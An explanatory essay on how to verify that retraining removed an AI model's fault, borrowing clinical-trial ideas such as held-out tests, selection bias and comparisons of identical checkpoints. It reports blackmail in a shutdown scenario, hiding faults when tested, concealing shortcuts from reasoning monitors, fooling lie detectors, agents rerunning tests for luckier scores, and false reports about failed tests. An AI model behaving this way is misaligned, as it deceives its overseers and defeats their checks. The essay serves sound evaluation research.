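# Verifying that an AI correction worked: where methods for evaluating human treatments fail to transfer

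## How treatments for people are tested, and what an AI correction is

An AI correction is a change that a developer makes to a model, usually by further training, to remove a known fault in its behaviour, such as flattery, invented references or false reports about finished work. Afterwards, the developer has to find out whether the fault has gone or has only stopped showing. Medicine, psychotherapy and offender rehabilitation have long had a similar problem, because people sometimes get better for reasons unrelated to their treatment, or behave well only while being watched. Researchers in those fields have spent decades developing methods to distinguish these cases from real treatment effects. These methods are the obvious ones to borrow, but some hardly work on AI models, while others work better on them than on people.

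### The parts of a treatment trial

If a doctor gives a new insomnia pill to 200 poor sleepers and most of them sleep better a month later, that is weak evidence that the pill works. People tend to see a doctor when their sleep is at its worst, so many of the 200 would have improved anyway, and others sleep better because they expect to. The doctor needs to know how the same people would have slept without the pill, which nobody can observe.

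A comparison group substitutes for the missing observation. Other poor sleepers take a dummy pill, or the usual treatment, over the same month. Recovery due to time, attention and hope should appear in both groups, so the difference between them estimates the pill's effect.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how similar the groups are. If doctors choose who gets the pill, they may choose younger and healthier patients, which would make the pill look more effective than it is. Genin and Grote (2021) explain in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI* that random assignment makes age, wealth, severity of illness and other traits statistically independent of the treatment a patient receives. This prevents systematic imbalances, though chance imbalances remain, especially in small trials. The person enrolling patients must also not know which treatment comes next, or they could hold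 back a very sick patient until the dummy pill came up. Many trials therefore use sealed envelopes or central telephone lines to conceal the next assignment.

Randomisation happens once, at the start of a trial, and the trial can still go wrong afterwards. A doctor who knows that a patient is on the dummy pill may prescribe something extra to compensate, and the trial will then understate the benefit of the real one. Someone scoring sleep diaries may read the doubtful entries generously for the treated group. Blinding, which means keeping patients, doctors and scorers from knowing who received what, protects against both problems. But participants still know that they are in a study and may behave differently because of it, a limit of blinding that matters a good deal for AI. Researchers call this the Hawthorne effect. The comparison stays fair if both groups change alike, but Genin and Grote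 point out that it remains hard to predict how the treatment will affect people who no longer think anyone is observing them.

Researchers should choose the outcome measure before they see any results. If they record twenty unrelated outcomes and accept the usual one-in-twenty risk of a false alarm on each, a useless pill has about a 64% chance of appearing to work on at least one. They should also measure the outcome that matters. A surrogate endpoint is a substitute measurement, such as a blood marker instead of survival, and it can mislead. For instance, many studies of medical AI report how accurately a system spots small growths in the bowel, but finding more of them may prevent cancer or may only lead to needless surgery.

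Finally, follow-up measures the outcome some time after treatment has ended, to catch relapse and late harm. A sleeping pill may lose its effect in the second month, and studies of offender treatment often wait years to count reconvictions. Some participants will have dropped out by then, quite possibly those the treatment didn't help, so an honest report has to account for them. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out a 30-item checklist of what the report of a randomised trial should contain. The checklist includes all of these parts: the comparator, the method of assignment, who was blind to it, the outcomes chosen in advance, the follow-up dates and the losses. Because it covers only reporting, a badly designed trial can satisfy every item if its report describes the defects candidly.

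### What retraining does to a language model

A language model is a program that continues text using billions of numbers, called weights, that were set during training. It converts the text so far into numbers and combines them with the weights, through many multiplications and additions, to calculate a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. It then draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This random drawing, called sampling, is why the same question can get different answers. In a much simplified example, the words "The tests" might have an 88% chance of continuing with "failed" and a 12% chance of continuing with "passed". Estimating these probabilities from the model's output takes many draws.

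Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples. For each example, the training program calculates how probable the desired reply is under the model's current weights, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that makes that reply more probable. It repeats this thousands of times. In another common form of training, the model produces its own replies, a person or another program scores them, and the training program shifts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely.

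The weights that produce a fault also produce much of the model's other behaviour, so there is no separate faulty rule that someone could find and delete. Training acts directly only on the replies included in it, and its effect on the model's replies to other prompts depends on how the weights happened to change. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, argues that this kind of training substantially alters both the weights and the behavioural dispositions, rejecting the view, sometimes found in the philosophical literature, that it is only surface polish. However, training on an evaluator's approval can reward a shortcut as readily as a good habit.

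### One fault and four possible results

In an invented example, a coding assistant (a language model that writes and tests software) tells users that the tests passed in 12% of the cases in which they failed. When asked, it admits this. The developer fine-tunes it on examples of honest reporting, and the measured rate falls to 0.4%. Both figures come from comparing the assistant's messages with the test logs.

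Chance does not explain a fall of that size, provided the developer tested enough cases. In 1,000 failing runs, the old assistant would make about 120 false reports, and rarely fewer than 100 or more than 140. The new one makes about four. With only 20 failing runs, the old assistant would have had roughly an 8% chance of making no false reports. The assistant has therefore changed, but probably not in its ability to read a test log, since it could already give the right answer when asked. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) makes the same distinction between what an AI system can do and what it is inclined to do, and shows that systems with similar abilities can perform differently, in predictable ways, because they differ in traits such as risk aversion. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) includes biases, stylistic preferences and personality-like traits among such tendencies.

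A model's disposition is what it tends to do across situations, including ones nobody has tested yet. The untested situations are the difficult part, because 0.4% is compatible with very different behavior in them.

The fault may be gone or nearly gone. In that case, the assistant now reports failed tests honestly wherever it is used, and the remaining 0.4% are scattered mistakes.

The fault may also survive only in some contexts. Suppose the developer checked 2,000 failing runs and found eight false reports, all from the ten runs in which the user had mentioned a release deadline. The overall rate of false reports is 0.4%, but it is 80% when the user mentions a deadline, so a team that does so in every request will encounter the fault most of the time. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes this pattern with three common remedies, which can appear to succeed while bad behaviour persists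 when the prompt contains certain cues.

A third possibility is concealment, in which the assistant reports honestly when a request looks like a test and reverts when it looks like ordinary work. This requires some evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested. The 0.4% figure would then be correct for tests but would not measure how the assistant behaves outside them.

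Another possibility is that the correction changed only the assistant's self-report, meaning what it says about its own tendencies. The assistant would then deny misreporting test results when asked, but still misreport them in 12% of cases. The comparison with the logs rules this out for the runs the developer checked. If the developer had instead counted false reports by asking the assistant to admit them, a model that had only learned to deny them could have produced the same 0.4%. A changed self-report can also accompany any of the other results.

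All of this assumes that the measurement is sound, and it may not be. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (2026) describes an attempt to train dispositions into small language models. The first evaluation showed large gains on two measures, but a second check found that both gains were artifacts. A later method used the model's internal state to judge when to be confident. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.683 on data like that used to build it, but only 0.516 on fresh data. The models were tiny by current standards, so the failure is little evidence about whether larger ones can acquire dispositions, but measurements of larger models can also be wrong.

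### The packed glass

Philosophers often use a wine glass wrapped in packing material as an example of something that behaves well without having changed. The glass does not break when struck, but most people would still call it fragile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives this case, which goes back to Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird in the 1990s, as a counterexample to the simplest account of dispositions. On that account, a thing is disposed to break when struck if, and only if, it would break if someone struck it. The packing is a mask, meaning that it leaves the glass as it was but interrupts the process that leads from the blow to the breakage.

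The coding assistant still misreports now and then, but this does not rule out a mask. Turyn argues in *On dispositional masks* that a mask may only make a disposition less likely to show. Bubble wrap that cuts a glass's chance of breaking from 100% to 10% is still a mask on the occasion when the glass breaks. The fall in misreporting from 12% to 0.4% could therefore mean that the correction weakened the assistant's disposition to misreport, or that it only masked it. A record of what happened cannot settle which, because knowing whether a disposition is masked requires knowing what would happen in other circumstances, such as with the bubble wrap removed.

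Unlike a mask, what philosophers call a fink changes the thing itself at the critical moment. Turyn's example, borrowed from David Lewis, is a sorcerer who is fond of a certain glass and alters its structure whenever someone drops it. In ordinary use, a model's weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, whether or not the conversation is a test. An assistant that is honest in tests and dishonest at work is therefore the same weights responding to different prompts. Its concealment is a mask rather than a fink, so whatever produces the fault is present in the model during the test.

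Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen dispute the story about the glass. They hold that a packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing, which is a different disposition. Their view has some appeal for AI. The packing around a glass is a separate object, but the fault in a retrained model and whatever holds it back lie in the same weights, and users receive the two together. Turyn grants that the glass and its wrapping, taken as one object, are not disposed to break. Philosophers also disagree about whether a mask can be inside the thing it masks.

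The disagreement matters little to a developer, because both camps agree that the glass would break if someone unwrapped it and struck it. A model may well lose its wrapping, since users write strange prompts and customers sometimes fine-tune a model again for their own purposes.

Zare argues more generally that the same acceptable answer can come from a stable grasp of the relevant value, a rule of thumb tied to the look of a test, a shortcut to reward, or deliberate deception, and that behaviour in a sample of situations does not show which. Zare also cites experimental evidence. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted hidden faults in language models and found that the faults could survive several kinds of safety training. They also found that training against prompts built to provoke the faulty behaviour could teach a model to hide it. Because the researchers planted the faults deliberately,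 the work shows that masking can happen but not how often it does.

### Testing AI as one tests a drug

Nobody can tell from a model's weights whether a correction worked, so the natural response is to test more thoroughly, and medicine offers a precedent. Aspirin had been on sale for some seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it dulls pain. In 2019 the ethicist Alex John London argued from cases like this that doctors may rely on opaque AI without an explanation of how it works, so long as careful testing has shown that it does. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, lay out the argument in steps. Knowledge of drugs consists largely of associations between taking something and getting better, those associations do not rest on a worked-out theory, and the mechanism behind them is often obscure. Medicine deals with this by running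 trials. Machine-learning systems have the same three features, so trials ought to work for them too. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this position the Validation View, which holds that a clinician is justified in using a system's output if the system has passed the standards that apply to drugs and medical devices.

Ratti and Zuchowski are sympathetic to the argument but deny that its conclusion follows. Even in medicine, obscure mechanisms and missing theory don't imply that trials will work. Doctors learned from practice that trials work. The three features AI shares with medicine are therefore a reason to try something similar, but they don't predict success. Such analogies are sometimes productive. In the 1950s the physicist George Gamow treated the relation between DNA and proteins as a code-breaking problem, which gave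 molecular biologists a productive line of research. Lord Kelvin treated atoms as vortices, but his approach failed, apparently because atoms have an inner structure that vortex theory could not capture.

They add that nobody can copy the procedures unchanged. A drug trial shows how a drug performs in a particular setting: at this dose, for these patients, with this outcome, and within limits beyond which it stops being useful. An AI system needs its own evidence of reliability, both where it was tested and in any new place. Their most striking example is a system that was reported to recognise 32 types of cancer from traces of microbes in tumour samples, with 95% to 100% accuracy. Other researchers later showed that the supposed microbial signatures were not there. Much of the "microbial" material was probably human DNA, partly because the reference databases contained mislabelled human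 sequences.

Holm objects to the Validation View on other grounds. If an opaque system advises a patient with breast cancer to have both breasts removed, the patient is entitled to ask why, and "it has a good record" is a poor answer when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together. This is a serious point about medical consent, but it has less bearing on whether a correction worked, which is a question of fact. Ratti and Zuchowski's argument bears directly on that question, because if they are right, each clinical trial method must still be shown to be useful for AI.

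In a trial of medical AI, the AI is the treatment and people receive it. *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, an earlier draft of Ratti and Zuchowski's argument, describes a breast-screening trial that randomly assigned 80,033 women to have their scans read either by two people or by one person and an AI system. Early results showed similar rates of cancer detection and less work for the staff. In a correction, the retraining is the treatment and the model is the patient, so the relevant comparison is between models and human patients. They differ in at least five ways that affect testing.

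A developer can make an identical copy of a model's saved weights, called a checkpoint, and apply the correction to only one of the two, whereas a clinician cannot observe the same patient both treated and untreated at the same time. The developer can also resample, which means returning to the point where the failed test log arrived and generating the reply again, a thousand times if necessary, with or without changing some detail. Developers can inspect every weight and intermediate calculation in the model, although having these numbers is far from understanding them.

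The remaining differences make the developer's job harder. First, unlike a patient, a model does not heal or relapse while it sits on a server, because its weights do not change. Repeating the same test a year later would therefore reveal nothing that a larger test could not have revealed on the first day. Second, fine-tuning raises whatever score the developer trains on, whereas a sleeping pill does not act on the diary that records its effects. If that score comes from the same kind of test that will later be used to judge the correction, the model can learn to pass the test and keep the fault.

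## Setting tests aside before the correction is trained

People under assessment also learn what the assessor wants. A patient who fills in the same depression questionnaire every fortnight soon knows which answers will end the sessions, and a prisoner preparing for a parole hearing can ask other prisoners what the board likes to hear. This weakens before-and-after scores in human studies, but the effect is limited because a therapist may see a patient only twenty times and look at the questionnaire now and then. Fine-tuning roughly amounts to adjusting a model thousands of times and keeping whatever changes improve the score.

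Models are easier to retest than patients. Patients remember a questionnaire, so taking it can change how they answer next time. Testing a model does not change its weights, so a developer can run the same test on one checkpoint a hundred times without affecting the test's reliability. A test becomes less reliable when the developer trains on it, uses it to choose between versions, or publishes it where later models will learn from it. Every correction therefore needs at least one held-out test, whose items and results play no part in training or in choosing between versions.

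### Training on the test

In 2025 Anthropic published a test that places a model in a fictional ethical dilemma, such as a chance to blackmail an engineer who is about to shut it down. Its own Claude models sometimes blackmailed the engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to correct this. The researchers first generated dilemmas built like those in the test and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. The rate of misbehaviour, averaged over three similar tests, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the training data also reasoned openly about ethics in its replies, the rate fell to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

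Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test nearly eliminated the fault in a before-and-after comparison, but it did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

Training worked better with conversations that looked nothing like the test. In these, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. About 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this material improved results on the original test as much as 85 million tokens of lookalike dilemmas had, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. This improvement is more convincing because the model could not have got it by learning what the original test looks like.

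The released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included the lookalike dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training did not include them. This evidence is less conclusive because the two models also differ in many other ways.

### Choosing by the test

A developer who picks whichever version scores best on a test can no longer use that test as an unbiased check of the chosen version, even if every test item was kept out of the training data. Suppose a team trains 20 candidate corrections for the coding assistant that misreported failed tests. All 20 are equally effective, lowering the true rate of false reports from 12% to 5%. The team doesn't know this and tests each candidate on 400 independent tasks.

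At a true rate of 5%, each candidate should make about 20 false reports in 400 tasks. The standard error, or typical chance variation in the measured rate, is the square root of 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400, about 1.1 percentage points. When 20 results follow a bell curve, the lowest is on average about 1.87 standard errors below the mean. The best candidate will therefore score about 3% on average, or 12 false reports. The team picks that candidate and records 3%, but its expected score on 400 fresh tasks is still 5%.

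A lower score on new tasks would look like a relapse, but the model has not changed. The team selected a lucky score, and the luck did not carry over, for the same reason that many poor sleepers improve without a pill. Picking the top scorer is still sensible because, if the candidates really differ, it is probably one of the better ones, even though its original score overstates its performance.

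The size of the error depends on the number of candidates and the size of the test. With 150 equal candidates, the best would score about 2.4%. With 20 candidates and 4,000 tasks each, it would score about 4.4%, which is close to the true rate. But the tasks must be independent. Four hundred rewordings of 40 scenarios contain much less information than 400 different scenarios, because a model that fails one wording will often fail the rest.

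### Publishing the test

Developers train new models on large amounts of text, much of it from the web, where researchers also publish their tests and discuss the answers. A patient can look up a questionnaire too, but that affects only one patient, while a published test can end up in the training data of every developer's later models.

Kutasov and colleagues could rule this out for their experiments because the two models they mainly used had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. Models trained on newer text won't have that protection. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) has a section on contamination of evaluation data. Outsiders can check a test only if they can see it, so a developer may want to publish one version and keep another of the same kind private.

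### Penalising what a monitor can see

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, often another model, can search this text for signs of cheating. Such monitoring is a useful way to measure a fault as long as nobody trains the model against it.

Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts reach its new model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning a high score without doing the task, for instance by writing code that recognises the checks and returns the expected answers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's safety work on the model in October, including this case. To estimate the penalty's effect, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's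 *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

During that run, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so anyone counting open discussion of shortcuts would have reported a success. But signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If shortcuts also became 26% more common, the number of unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46 for every 100 shortcuts at the start. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model's mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This is one small run, but the comparison makes the penalty the likely reason the model mentioned its shortcuts less often.

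Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had seen something similar in 2025, when they penalised a model whenever a monitor found a plan to cheat in its chain of thought. The model's reasoning changed in ways that avoided setting off the monitor, according to the summary in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025). Google's stated policy, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal.

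A developer can spoil a measure even if it plays no direct part in training. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes puzzle-solving experiments on a small model in which penalizing only the final answer also changed what the reasoning showed. The model writes its answer as a continuation of its reasoning, so innocent-looking reasoning makes an innocent-looking answer more likely, and training that rewards the answer strengthens both.

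Training against a detector does not always backfire, and Cundy and Gleave identified some of the conditions that determine whether it does. They built about 65,000 examples in which a model has been told certain facts and a user asks about them, each with a truthful reply and a lie. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. To help label the training data, they used a lie detector, a simple statistical model applied to the language model's internal activity. A truthful reply scored 1 point, a lie that the detector caught scored −1, and a lie that it missed scored 2. Undetected lies therefore scored highest, as they might with human raters who prefer a pleasant falsehood.

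The quality of the detector mattered most when the model learned by trying several replies to each question and receiving a score for each. The model lied in 8% of its replies after training with a detector that caught 95% of lies, and in 93% after training with one that caught 57%. A good detector misses few lies, so training has little chance to reinforce them. A strong penalty for drifting from the original, honest model also helped, bringing lying close to zero even with a detector that caught only about 70% of lies. Models that learned from fixed pairs of replies, rather than by trying their own, were mostly honest too. One trained with a detector that caught 82% of lies lied in 15% of its replies.

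These results are informative because Cundy and Gleave had a second measure, a separate model that compared each reply with the facts in the example and agreed with human judges 91% of the time. The detector used in training would have passed nearly all of the replies from the model that lied 93% of the time. It is unclear how far the thresholds apply elsewhere, since the experiments covered one dataset and models of at most 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards. *The Obfuscation Atlas* examines the same question in a more realistic coding task, where models cheat by writing the expected test results into their code. Training against a deception detector again left some models honest and others better at hiding the deception.

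A filter on training data has the same weakness if someone can repeatedly submit harmful data and learn each time whether the filter caught it. They could end up with data that the filter misses, and passing the filter would then be poor evidence that a model trained on that data will behave well.

### Improving one fault and worsening another

A correction can also pass a sound test of the behavior it targets while doing damage elsewhere. Consistency training, for example, trains a model to give matching responses to related versions of a prompt, or to agree with answers it has generated and selected itself. Developers like it because nobody has to write the correct answers. But if the model is consistently wrong, the method may reinforce the error.

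Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tried seven such methods on 108 model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known fault to test ways of finding or removing it. Across several hundred runs, consistency training reduced reward hacking, the kind of shortcut-taking that Google penalised, in 63% of cases. It reduced emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that spreads from narrow harmful training, in 72%. Sycophancy, here a readiness to confirm a user's wrong arithmetic, fell in only 25% of runs and usually grew. One method lowered reward hacking by 55 percentage points on average but raised sycophancy by 19.

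The proposed explanation is that faults differ in how stable they are. The models' shortcuts varied widely from one response to another, whereas their flattery followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, and training a model to agree with itself strengthens such a pattern. Sycophancy rose sharply in models that had received only basic training (by about 20 points in one comparison) but hardly at all in versions already trained to follow instructions. An earlier study found that consistency training reduces sycophancy, probably because the models it used usually gave honest answers to begin with.

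Each of these models had one planted fault, so the experiment only comes close to showing a single correction that fixes one fault and worsens another in the same model. On a separate test of compliance with harmful requests, scored from 0 to 1, the average rose from 0.003 before consistency training to 0.113 after, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. A developer who tested only for reward hacking would have missed this increase.

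### A search that kept its final test apart

The best case for corrections that survive a reserved test comes from a project that selected heavily among candidate methods. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that looked for ways to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and unsupported claims. Teams of five agents proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and saw its score, then repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

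So much trial and error could easily have produced methods that only suited the tests. Each fault therefore had three to five sets of test questions from different sources, and a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve results on even one set. The agents never saw the questions. They submitted their trained models to a separate evaluator, after a monitor had read their code and rejected any that used test data. Each fault also had a hidden test that the agents were not told about, and the operating system blocked their access to its data. For each of the ten faults, the model trained with the top-scoring method did better on the hidden test than the uncorrected model.

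Chen and colleagues then used the hidden test to decide which of the leading methods to study further. They therefore treated it as part of the selection and relied for the final judgement on another test, Petri, which they had not used to select anything. Petri is an automated auditor that generates new scenarios and questions a model over several turns. The corrected models did better than the uncorrected ones for almost every fault and conversation length, and this also held for larger models. When the agents had only one set of questions to work on, the improvement did not generalise.

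The safeguards had gaps. The hidden test for power seeking used other games from the collection the agents had worked on, so it was a fairly easy test of generalisation. The ability to follow instructions fell for all ten faults, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points, but every method passed the checks on general abilities because they had too few questions to distinguish drops of that size from chance.

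A monitor also caught 39 attempts at cheating among 1,601 proposed methods. In 26 of these, the agent deliberately exploited the selection effect by retesting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. One such rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that even an honest winner has an inflated score, because it is the best of about 150. The hidden test and the audit are therefore better evidence than the leaderboard.

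In a later experiment, the agents worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and this time they were trying to raise its Petri scores. After more than 50 attempts, their best version scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This is an impressive result for about 2,400 training examples. But the Petri audit, which gave strong evidence in the main study, gives weaker evidence here because the agents had used its scores as their target.

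### Keeping a reserve

Before-and-after scores on a known measure are weaker evidence for a model than for a patient. A patient's score can gradually stop reflecting their health, but a developer can make a model's score stop reflecting its behaviour in an afternoon, sometimes by accident. The remedy is to set tests aside before training starts and use them sparingly, because each use makes them less reliable. Three sets of tests are enough for most corrections.

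| | Practice test | Selection test | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Training and debugging | Choosing between candidates | Judging the chosen candidate |
| Who sees the items | The team making the correction | Only the people running the test | A holder outside the team |
| How often | As often as the team likes | Once per candidate | Once per correction |
| When to replace it | When it no longer separates good versions from bad | After each round of selection | When its results lead to more training, or its items become public |

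The final test should differ from the training data in more than its wording. For the coding assistant, it could use other programming languages, longer jobs and users with different reasons to want good news. The test should score what the assistant did, as shown in the test logs, rather than what it wrote about its intentions. It should also cover ordinary abilities and faults the correction did not target. Measurements taken inside the model can also be reserved for the final test if they have not been used in training.

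Whoever holds the reserved tests should gain nothing if the correction passes. A separate evaluation team or an outside organisation could do this, in a role like that of the central telephone line in a drug trial. Even well-meaning people can leak tests, because leaks are often technical errors. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a bug exposed the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training reward in about 8% of episodes. The same bug had affected two earlier models without anyone noticing.

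Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests reading 100 random samples of exactly what the reward program receives. With 8% of episodes affected, such a sample would miss the problem only about once in 4,000 tries. It would almost always miss an earlier leak that affected fewer than one episode in 10,000. For rare leaks, Redwood proposes an automatic check that changes only the reasoning in many episodes and tests whether the reward changes.

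The limit on consultations follows from the same arithmetic as the selection effect. Say the final test has 400 tasks and allows at most 12 false reports, or 3%. A correction with a true rate of 5% has about a 4% chance of passing by luck. If the team retrains after each failure but the true rate stays at 5%, its chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts is slightly better than even. The holder should therefore report the overall result but withhold the items. If the team needs to examine the failures, those items move to the practice set and the next attempt uses new ones. A bank of 2,000 tasks would allow five attempts of 400 tasks each.

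A reserved test can also leak unnoticed, for example if a contractor copies some items into a training set. The holder can check for this by occasionally writing a small batch of new tasks and comparing the scores. If the assistant makes false reports in 3% of the old tasks and 5% of the new ones, and the batches are large enough to rule out chance, either the old test has leaked or the new tasks are harder. The developer can find out which by running both batches on the saved checkpoint from before the correction.

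## Comparing corrected and uncorrected copies

The checkpoint from before the correction can expose a leaked test. It also lets evaluators test the original, untreated subject even after the correction has been made, which is impossible in a trial on people.

*Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) gives the classic explanation of why human trials can't directly measure a treatment's effect on one person. Suppose a fourth-grade pupil could take either a new year-long arithmetic course or the ordinary one. The effect of the new course on that pupil is Y(new) − Y(old), where Y(new) is the test score the pupil would get after the new course and Y(old) is the score the same pupil would get after the ordinary one. But the pupil can take only one course that year, so one of the scores will never exist and nobody can observe the difference. Holland called this the fundamental problem of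 causal inference.

The same unit cannot be observed both with and without a treatment. A randomised trial gets around this by comparing two groups, which gives an estimate of the average effect but not of the effect on any individual. Another method is to find two units so alike that one can stand in for the other, as a chemist does by preparing two identical samples. Holland warned that careful preparation makes it plausible that the units are alike enough but does not prove it.

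The comparison assumes that the two units were alike before one was treated. Two copies of a checkpoint meet this assumption about as fully as anything can, because the developer can confirm that every weight is the same before correcting one of them. Each copy's rate of false reports is still estimated from a sample of replies, but the developer can reduce the error by sampling more. In a study of pupils, no amount of extra data would show how the same pupil would have done that year under the other treatment.

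A developer can also try ten corrections, each on a fresh copy of the original model. The effects of an earlier treatment on a person usually can't be erased, as Campbell and Stanley (1963) point out in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, so someone who has been through one therapy carries its effects into the test of the next.

### Better research subjects than people

Some people are optimistic about controlling AI partly because they expect research on it to progress much faster than research on influencing people. Researchers can restore an AI to its exact original state after every experiment, so experiments cannot interfere with each other and it is much easier to isolate a variable or repeat a result. Models also cost far less than human volunteers, and researchers can test them in millions of situations and control everything they read. A method that works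 on one copy works on all the others, which justifies spending a lot on finding it.

Critics reply that future systems may learn continually, as brains do. Such a system would change slightly with whatever it read, which would cast doubt on every earlier experiment. Optimists answer that experimenters could study the learning too, by letting copies learn in different surroundings and comparing the results. That seems right, though the copies would be identical only at the start. Even today, some assistants save notes from one session to the next, and the developer has to restore those notes along with the weights.

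The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reaches a similar view by comparing AI research with psychology. Psychologists learn most of what they know about human motives by watching behaviour, but controlled experiments on people are slow, expensive, often artificial, and restricted by ethics and law. With a model, researchers could study what he calls its accessible behavioural profile, meaning everything it does across all the inputs that are safe and available for testing. He imagines a button that researchers could press after every change to the model to see a summary of this profile. If they found something worrying, they could vary the prompt until they knew what triggered it, and other AI systems could do most of this testing. Comparing the profiles of corrected and uncorrected copies would cover far more than the fault a correction targets, including side effects like the rise in harmful compliance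 that Africa and Mani found.

Carlsmith also describes the limits of this approach. The most important inputs would give a model a real chance to do catastrophic harm, so nobody can safely test them. As models become more capable, fewer inputs remain safe to test. Even on safe inputs, people may be unable to judge whether long and complicated work is honest. Other inputs are impractical to test, such as tasks that take many months. A model might also deliberately mislead its testers, and Carlsmith thinks it would be hard to identify one that did this well with behavioural tests alone. Models' internal workings remain hard to understand. And if AI systems matter morally, some of the experiments may be wrong to run.

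How much these limits matter depends on the fault. Most of them don't apply to the coding assistant, because its false reports about failed tests occur in ordinary, harmless work and evaluators can check them against the logs. Deliberate deception remains a problem. Nearly all of the limits apply to a correction meant to stop a model from sabotaging its developer. In that case, even a perfect comparison of two copies on safe prompts doesn't show what the correction did on other prompts.

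### Giving both copies the same tasks

When a comparison is possible, both copies should attempt the same tasks. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends comparing two systems item by item, because the same items tend to be hard for both and the matched differences are less noisy than the separate scores.

Testing both copies on the same tasks can greatly reduce the standard error of the measured improvement. Suppose a coding assistant makes false reports half the time on the 10% of tasks that are tricky and 2% of the time on the rest, for an overall rate of 6.8% (0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 2%). A correction halves both rates, so the true improvement is 3.4 points. The developer tests each copy on 1,000 randomly chosen tasks and runs every task twenty times. The standard error is about 0.29 points if the copies share the same tasks, but about 0.54 points if they get different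 ones, because one copy may happen to receive more of the tricky tasks. With separate tasks, the developer would need more than three times as many per copy to get the same precision.

### Many outputs, one subject

The 20,000 outputs from each copy in that example are closer to 20,000 measurements of one patient than to a trial with 20,000 patients.

Campbell and Stanley warned education researchers against treating pupils as independent tests of a teaching method when whole classrooms are assigned to it. Thirty pupils in one room are not thirty independent tests, because they share a teacher and the same disruptions. The correct analysis treats the class average as the basic observation and judges the method against the variation between classes. A training run resembles a classroom in this respect, because everything the finished model writes reflects the same accidents of training, such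 as the order of the examples.

Whether this matters depends on what the developer wants to know. Someone about to release a corrected model needs to know whether that model still misreports test results, and more outputs from it will answer that more precisely. Someone choosing a correction method for future models needs to know how well the method works in general, which only more training runs can show. That general result may be little help in judging a particular model. Holland notes that when effects vary a lot between units, the average may be irrelevant to a particular unit, however carefully researchers estimate it.

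Suppose a correction method leaves an average fault rate of 5%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between runs. One run might produce a model that misreports 2% of the time, and another a model that does so 8% of the time. With 10,000 independent outputs from a single run, the standard error for that model's own rate is the square root of 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.2 points. As an estimate of the method's average, the same measurement has a standard error of the square root of 3² + 0.2², or about 3.0 points, because it also includes the variation between runs.

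If the developer instead takes the same total number of outputs as 1,000 from each of ten runs, the sampling error within each run rises to about 0.7 points, but random variation between runs partly averages out. The standard error for the method becomes √((3² + 0.7²) ÷ 10), or about 1.0 points.

| Training runs | Outputs from each run | Standard error for the method's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.1 points |
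| 1 | 10,000 | 3.0 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.0 points |

Ten training runs with 100 outputs each are much more informative about the method than one run with 10,000, but an extra run usually costs far more than extra outputs.

### How much training runs differ

The 3-point figure is invented, but measured differences between runs can be at least this large. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on harmless instructions and answers. They trained each combination of model and data five times, changing only the seed, and gave every model 440 requests it should have refused. In the most extreme case, the share of requests a model fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed.

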